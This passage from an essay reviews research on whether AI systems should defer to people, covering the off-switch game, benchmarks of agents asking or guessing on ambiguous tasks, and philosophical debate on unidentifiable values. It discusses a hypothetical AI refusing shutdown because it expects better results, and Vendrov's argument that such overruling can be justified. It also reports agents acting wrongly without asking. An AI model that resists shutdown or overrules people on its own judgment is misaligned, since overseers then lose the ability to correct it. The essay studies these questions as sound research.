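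Two other obvious remedies, giving the AI less information and letting it send the human more messages, can also backfire by making it defer less often. Garber and colleagues construct games in which one extra message takes the AI from always asking to hardly ever asking. These results show that such cases exist, but not how common they are. In each case, deferring less is the best policy for the human and AI together, given that the AI has the right goal. If its goal is wrong, the same loss of deference could be harmful.

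This reason to defer doesn't depend on uncertainty about values, so unidentifiable values neither create nor remove it. But a person can often tell the AI a fact and let it decide, and if she can tell it everything she has observed, it again has no need to defer. Very capable AIs are also the most likely to know more than she does, since they might have more sensors and think faster.

### What present agents do

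Current AI agents are language models trained to carry out tasks. They don't keep a list of candidate reward functions with a probability for each, so none of these results applies to them directly. Benavoli and colleagues argue that a robot must explicitly represent its uncertainty about a person's utility if it is to stay under the supervision of someone who makes mistakes, and that standard neural networks don't do this.

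An agent can still state how confident it is, but its stated confidence may be a poor guide to whether it will succeed. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared late in the task.

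Several groups have measured whether agents ask or guess when instructions leave something out. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents vague instructions for maintaining software systems, such as deleting "the old one" when several things were old. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed or blurred the goals, context or constraints of 48 computer tasks, and made 20,160 runs. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested agents on office work in a simulated company. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) had simulated users of different ages and backgrounds request the same web tasks in their own words. Some results vary with the *harness*, the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools.

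| Study | How often the agents asked |
|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | 1.7% to 44.5% of runs, depending on model and harness |
| Huang and colleagues | 8.5% to 10.7% with three harnesses, 26.6% with a fourth |
| *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* | GPT-5.2 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 23%, Gemini 3 Flash 0% |
| Li and colleagues | 609 questions in 3,330 runs, across nine models |

In theory, agents should ask more when more is at stake. If every value in the off-switch game grows tenfold, so does Δ, but asking a question is no more bother than before. Ji and colleagues tested something close to this by describing the same operation either on a contained system or on a shared one, where a mistake would spread and could not be undone. The agents went ahead in 65.5 per cent of runs on the contained system and 64.0 per cent on the shared one. When they acted, they changed the wrong thing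 or too much in 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of runs, depending on the configuration.

How often a model asked depended a good deal on the harness. Codex-5.1-mini, for example, asked in 31.8 per cent of runs in its maker's own harness and in 10.5 per cent in another. A value learner's incentive to ask would come from its beliefs about the user, and changing the harness does not change those beliefs.

Agents also can't ask about something they don't know is missing, just as Robbie couldn't ask about the colour of the sky. When Huang and colleagues left out the restrictions on a task altogether, agents finished the work in 77.5 per cent of runs but never kept to the unstated restrictions in those runs. With full instructions, they did both in 76.5 per cent of runs.

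Asking more questions would not be enough by itself. Li and colleagues found that only 24 per cent of the agents' 609 questions were about a requirement that the user had left out. When they forced one of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra, to ask at least one question before acting, its average completion score on these requests fell from 0.434 to 0.421. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed several essential details from each of 300 programming and database tasks. Models that succeeded on 75 to 89 per cent of the tasks when given all the details succeeded on 4 to 24 per cent when they had to decide what to ask.

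Training can improve this. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for asking relevant questions, and it then asked better ones and completed more tasks, including in a domain it had not trained on. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude is trained to ask when a task is ambiguous. In about 500,000 sessions with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions, however, that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

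A trained habit of asking could outlast a model's uncertainty, since nothing forces the habit to fade as the model learns. It could also disappear if developers rewarded finished work more than good questions. Liu and colleagues want agents to work out requirements from the project and meet them before the user is aware of them. Eight leading models are still far from doing this. Their success rates fall by 53 to 67 percentage points when they receive a partial instruction instead of a full one. As agents get better at working out requirements themselves, they will have less need to consult anyone.

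Some researchers are trying to bring agents closer to the Bayesian model. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) treats a clarifying question as an update to the agent's beliefs about what the user wants, and scores the question by how far the answer moves those beliefs towards the user's true goal. Someone has to know that goal to calculate the score. The goal is easy to specify when a customer wants to return shoes, but nobody could specify it for Nora and her coffee.

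## Is it a mistake for the learner to stop deferring?

A learner that stops deferring to people may be right. The AI researcher Ivan Vendrov defended assistance games on these grounds in an online post about Yudkowsky's example of an AI with three candidate reward functions. In that example, which uses invented scores, the AI refuses to shut down because it expects to reach 100 by carrying on, while people would reach 70 without it. If the AI is correct, shutting it down would leave people 30 points worse off by their own standards. Otherwise, the AI has a false belief, and Vendrov expects more capable AIs to have fewer of those.

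The argument requires the AI's prior to give the true reward function a nonzero probability. Vendrov thinks that any advocate of assistance games would accept this condition and that such a prior is easy to describe. It could give some probability to every computer program that might represent a reward function, with shorter programs getting more. Calculating with that prior might be impossible in practice, but Vendrov regards this as a separate problem.

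On this view, what people call fully updated deference is a mixture of two other faults, a bad prior and commercial pressure. That pressure may lead developers to select AIs more for effective action than for accurate beliefs, and an AI could then be very capable and still be wrong about what people want.

*Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"*, a review of Russell's book by someone who had worked at his research centre, is less confident. The reviewer expects that even an AI whose model contains no errors will work out a person's whole policy, update on it and stop accepting correction. The reviewer suggests that "maybe this is fine" if knowing the policy is enough to extract the person's true preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that it isn't enough without further assumptions.

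### The easy goal inference problem

Paul Christiano replied to Vendrov that uncertainty about the reward function does not by itself keep an AI open to correction once it has taken in all the evidence. Someone still has to write a learning procedure that gives the right answer given unlimited data. Many researchers think this is very difficult, and they became interested in AIs that accept correction because such AIs might make it unnecessary. They mostly expect the prior to be wrong or the values to be unidentifiable, so they are unwilling to set these problems aside as Vendrov did.

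The *easy goal inference problem*, from an earlier post by Christiano, shows how much the learning procedure would have to do. Suppose an AI has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. It must produce a reasonable approximation of what that person wants, in any reasonable form. The problem is "easy" only in that the AI never runs short of data or time. Christiano thinks researchers have made very little progress on it.

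With such a table for Nora, a robot could predict every cup of coffee she would ever drink. If it copied the table, it would do only as well as she does. To do better, it has to know which entries are mistakes, which is why Christiano calls the model of human error "the main affair". Machine learning usually improves a model by making its predictions more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of Nora reproduces her mistakes. Asking what her brain is optimising doesn't help much either. Christiano suspects that the most principled answer would be something like reproductive success, which isn't what people mean by their values.

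A simple model of error can be good enough in a narrow domain such as driving, but Christiano doubts it would be enough for designing a city or running a company.

By the end of the exchange, Vendrov and Christiano disagreed about very little. Vendrov accepted that an assistance game is better understood as a precise statement of the problem than as a solution to it. Vendrov also thought that people enthusiastic about uncertainty should read about the easy goal inference problem rather than fully updated deference, because the former engages directly with the premises of their approach.

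### What a non-zero prior can guarantee

Giving the truth some probability is enough only if evidence can separate it from its rivals, which it can't do when they are prediction-identical. Let A be the correct account of a person. Once the evidence has eliminated every account that predicts something different,

P(A | all the evidence) = P(A) / Σ P(B)

where the sum runs over A and every account that is prediction-identical to it. If the prior gives the truth 1 per cent and its prediction-identical rivals 9 per cent between them, the truth ends up at 10 per cent, however capable the learner is. A prior that covers every program includes the truth, but it also includes all of these rivals.

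One reader asked Vendrov how an AI with such a prior would work out which candidates its observations favour. To do so, the AI would need a prior over planners as well as the one over reward functions.

Nora's robot easily satisfies Vendrov's condition, since it gives each account of her a probability of 50 per cent. If she likes coffee, switching her to decaf leaves her 40 worse off. Yet a more intelligent robot with the same prior would also believe that the odds are even, so Nora's robot has no false belief that greater intelligence would correct.

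To judge the robot by its average results instead, we would need to know what proportion of the people who behave exactly as Nora does are dependent on coffee. If half were, switching all of them would gain an average of 10 per person, although half of them would be worse off. But nobody could check whether the proportion is a half, a tenth or nine tenths. Another of Vendrov's readers made the related point that what counts as a mistake depends partly on the rule the designers gave the AI for learning values. By that rule, the AI's refusal to shut down might not be a mistake.

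Vendrov's argument still holds for questions that evidence can settle, and these may be most of the questions an AI faces. On those questions, a capable learner that overrules people will usually have a good reason.

### Does permanent deference ask for the impossible?

Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, argues that developers can't make an AI reliably open to correction just by testing it and fixing what goes wrong, because the flaws that testing misses may appear only when the AI has become more capable. In the comments, one reader objected that permanent deference is impossible, since a rational agent can't let people go on changing its mind indefinitely without ever concluding that they were confused or not telling the truth. The reader was willing to let an AI that reasons at least as well as people stop deferring eventually, because by then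 it would do at least as well without their corrections.

The reader didn't expect such an AI to stop listening. If the sun failed to rise in the east, people would soon change their minds about a belief they had been sure of, and so would a good Bayesian. About 30 bits of evidence should be enough to make the AI look for a hypothesis it had missed. Each bit doubles the odds, so 30 bits can bring odds of a billion to one against a hypothesis to roughly even.

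This is a good answer to the worry that a confident learner can't change its mind, but it doesn't help Nora. Her refusals provide no evidence for either account of her, and they are never unexpected enough to make the robot look for a missing hypothesis.

Gillen replied that an AI that learns from corrections in this way accepts them only up to a point, and that correctability is meant to work even when the designers have made mistakes. People may want permanent deference because they distrust the prior and want a safeguard that still works if it is wrong, rather than because they claim a right to change their minds forever.

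Gillen also notes that an agent could, in principle, remain unsure of some things permanently. It is easy to construct a toy prior that never updates certain abstract beliefs, such as the belief that the agent itself may be flawed. It is difficult to build this into a realistic general reasoner, which has to become confident about many other things.

The reader objected only to deriving permanent deference from Bayesian uncertainty. An agent that puts an order to stop ahead of its task, as in the designs of Nayebi and of Benavoli and colleagues, can defer without being uncertain. That isn't irrational, because obeying the order is part of its objective. The drawback is that the agent also defers when people are wrong.

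*Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"* prefers another design, the *approval-directed agent*. This agent estimates how highly a person would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. It wouldn't need to know whether Nora likes coffee or depends on it, because the two accounts make the same predictions, including about her ratings. The reviewer thinks errors in this design would do less harm because they would be unlikely to make the agent work against people. But the ratings could still reflect a craving, and one commenter pointed out that designers would have to specify what it means to consider something at length.

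### Is there a right answer to miss?

The dispute so far assumes that one account of Nora is correct. Christiano raises the possibility that progress in cognitive science will show that the question of what people want "wasn't well defined", rather than answer it.

Nora's values might be *undiscoverable*, meaning that she either likes coffee or depends on it, but no evidence can show which. In that case, a robot that switches her to decaf risks acting against her actual values. Her values might instead be *indeterminate*, meaning that no fact about her, hidden or otherwise, makes one account correct and the other wrong. The robot then can't be mistaken about which account is true. Its 50 per cent is not the probability of anything, and the 10 it expects to gain comes from how its designers weighted the two accounts.

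*Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* begins with the claim that people have no values unless we make strong assumptions about their rationality. Armstrong describes an agent that switches buttons whenever an outsider presses X, which is a useful test because nothing about the agent is hidden. X might override what the agent wants, as coercive brain surgery would, or change what it wants. Or the agent may have wanted the second button all along, and X releases it from tiresome social obligations that had kept it at the first.

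Anyone who has read the agent's program knows everything about the agent but still has no basis for choosing among these interpretations. Further investigation can't help, so it is natural to say that the agent's values are indeterminate.

We talk about what people want all the time, and Armstrong asks which assumptions allow us to, rather than concluding that we should stop. If we need normative assumptions to do this, a robot can misjudge Nora only by the standard of some set of them. Two robots with different assumptions could each be correct by their own standards, and people would have to decide which assumptions to use before they could say which robot was mistaken.

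But there may be more to Nora than to an agent that presses buttons. Whether she would be glad to be free of coffee seems to be a fact about how her life would feel to her, even if nobody else could confirm it. That is the best reason to think her values are undiscoverable rather than indeterminate.

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, holds that values are psychological facts. The value of an outcome to a person is how they would judge it if they encountered it, so people can value things they have never thought about. Their values are also connected. We can be confident that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because we know that people want to avoid injury. If a woman called Miriam gets a flu vaccination, we can infer that she wants to avoid having flu. De Font-Reaulx writes the value of an outcome o as

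V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

where r(o) is the value the outcome has in itself, and each Impact term is the value of the difference it makes to the chances of some other outcome x. An AI that learned these connections could predict how people would feel about a catastrophe that had never happened before. This supports Vendrov's optimism, because it suggests that a capable learner could work out most of what people want from a limited sample of their behaviour.

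It helps less with Nora's case. The effects of coffee on her sleep or her work belong in the sum, but they are the same in both accounts of her. The accounts differ on the sign of r, the value of coffee in itself. We could try to settle this by asking how she would judge a life without coffee, but we would then have to decide whether a judgement influenced by a craving should count. De Font-Reaulx leaves open a similar question about whether an AI should help a person to smoke if they do so only because they falsely believe that smoking is nearly harmless.

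### When there is no function to find

*The Specification Trap* gives a different argument for indeterminacy. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that fundamental values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If so, there are no correct weights for people to discover. A utility function ranks every pair of outcomes, so none can fully represent a person with such values.

An assistance game can't represent the possibility that Harriet has no utility function. Robbie can be unsure which one she has, but every candidate in his prior is a utility function. He will either become confident in the candidate that fits best or act on an average of several, and in both cases he will treat her unresolved conflicts as noise.

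Designers then can't meet Vendrov's condition, because they can't give a non-zero probability to a true reward function that doesn't exist. A wider prior would have helped Russell's robot, which misjudged the value of a paperclip, but adding more utility functions to Robbie's prior would not fix this problem.

A defender of assistance games can reply that an incomplete reward function may still be useful. Robbie rarely has to weigh liberty against mercy when choosing a hotel for Harriet, and an approximation that fails only in such conflicts might serve her well nearly all the time. *The Specification Trap* accepts that fixed specifications are often adequate for limited tools that people monitor, but it is concerned with more autonomous systems, which will have to act even when values conflict. Such a system could apply some hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a person every time.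 Asking every time would be impractical for a system that makes many decisions, and the answer would still show only what that person chose.

### Choices that people settle by making them

The Oxford philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, proposes building machines that recognise *hard choices*, where the options can be compared but neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang calls such options "on a par". Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026) gives the example of choosing between becoming a commercial lawyer and becoming a philosopher.

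A standard test for telling hard choices from ties is to improve one option slightly. If two careers were equally good, a slightly higher salary in one would make it the better choice. Often it wouldn't, so the careers weren't tied. Wang (2025) applies this test in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* to a student of Jean-Paul Sartre who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying at home with his elderly mother. The chance to contribute slightly more to the fight would not have settled the matter for him, even if he had known exactly how each option would turn out.

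When a machine finds a hard choice, Chang wants it to ask for human input. The person can *commit* to one option, which in Chang's view makes that option better. The person can also *drift* into an option, choosing it without committing, and the two options then remain on a par. According to Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, a report on a talk Chang gave in 2025, Chang accepts that a machine can predict how someone would commit, but argues that if the person hasn't committed, a machine that acts on the prediction will no longer share the person's values.

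Chang's view would give an AI a reason to defer that is missing from the off-switch game. In that game, a robot that can predict Harriet's answer gains nothing by waiting for it. Suppose Harriet is choosing between law and philosophy, and Robbie correctly predicts that she will commit to philosophy. On Chang's view, philosophy becomes the better career for her only when she commits to it. Her decision creates part of the value instead of revealing it, so Robbie can't replace it with a prediction, however much he learns about her.

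Chang distinguishes hard choices from uncertainty and from *indeterminacy*, which Chang uses to mean that a relevant concept is vague. Chang says that a coin flip is never an appropriate way to settle a hard choice, but that under uncertainty or indeterminacy, nothing about the options themselves forbids a machine from flipping one. If Nora's values were indeterminate in this narrower sense, her robot could pick one account of her at random without violating them.

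Wang agrees that hard choices exist, but objects that Chang doesn't make clear why machines need to recognise them. People have long relied on ordinary software that can't recognise them. Handing every hard choice to a person would also be impractical. A driverless car might meet many in one journey, and returning control to the driver each time would be dangerous. Some hard choices are trivial. Someone who can't decide between Lisbon and Barcelona for a holiday can reasonably pick one at random.

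A minority of philosophers reject the idea more completely. They think hard choices are hard only because people don't know enough, so one of the two careers is better for Harriet. If they are right, an AI that could identify the better career would again have a reason to overrule her.

Chang's proposal also depends on telling commitments apart from other decisions. Wang points out that someone who goes to Lisbon may have preferred it all along, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have thought about it until they came to prefer it. The trip looks the same in each case. If Nora says she has decided to be a coffee drinker, her robot could interpret this as a commitment or as the craving.

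Wang suggests that a machine could detect hard choices by using several reward models, each weighing the objectives slightly differently but within a permissible range. The machine would prefer an option if all the models favoured it, and treat the choice as hard if they conflicted. If the robot had one model for each account of Nora, the models would disagree about decaf, and a further rule could have the robot leave the decision to her.

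Engineers already use sets of possible weights to handle uncertainty, but Wang notes that they assume one set is correct. A designer could use Wang's method without knowing whether Nora's values are undiscoverable or indeterminate. The designer would still have to choose which models to include, and Nora's behaviour can't determine which ones belong.

### Who has the standing to decide?

Robbie has a reason to ask Harriet about a hotel because she knows something he doesn't. When a person's values are indeterminate, that reason disappears because the person has no hidden answer to give, and indeterminacy alone isn't a new reason to ask. If neither account of Nora is correct, her robot's choice is no more mistaken than hers.

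The case for leaving the choice to her must therefore rest on her standing to make it, since it is her life. A reader of Christiano's post similarly suggested that when a person's preference is undefined or very uncertain, an AI could give priority to the person's agency, even if this predictably satisfies their preferences less well. Wang also allows that people may want to reserve some trade-offs for themselves, even if AIs become able to make them.

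A reason based on standing doesn't weaken as the AI learns more, and it applies even if Nora's values can't be discovered. She may be no better than the robot at judging whether she is dependent, but she can still be the person entitled to decide what she drinks. The robot can't learn this from her behaviour, however, because the claim that her decision should count is itself a normative assumption that someone has to build in.

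Standing is harder to apply when it isn't clear which decision is hers. If she asks for coffee in the morning but wishes in the evening to give it up, the principle that she should decide doesn't tell the robot which to follow. If she is dependent on caffeine, obeying the morning request may mean obeying a craving she would be glad to lose. The main attraction of letting a well-informed AI overrule her is that it could avoid serving such cravings.

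Other choices don't belong to any one person. Wang describes research that simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers in the United States. Sharing livers over longer distances makes access fairer between regions but increases transport time and the risk of damage to the organ. The simulations can rule out policies that are worse than some other policy in every respect, and the researchers leave the choice among the rest to policymakers. An AI that deferred here would need to know whose decision to accept, and the patients and regions affected might disagree about that too.
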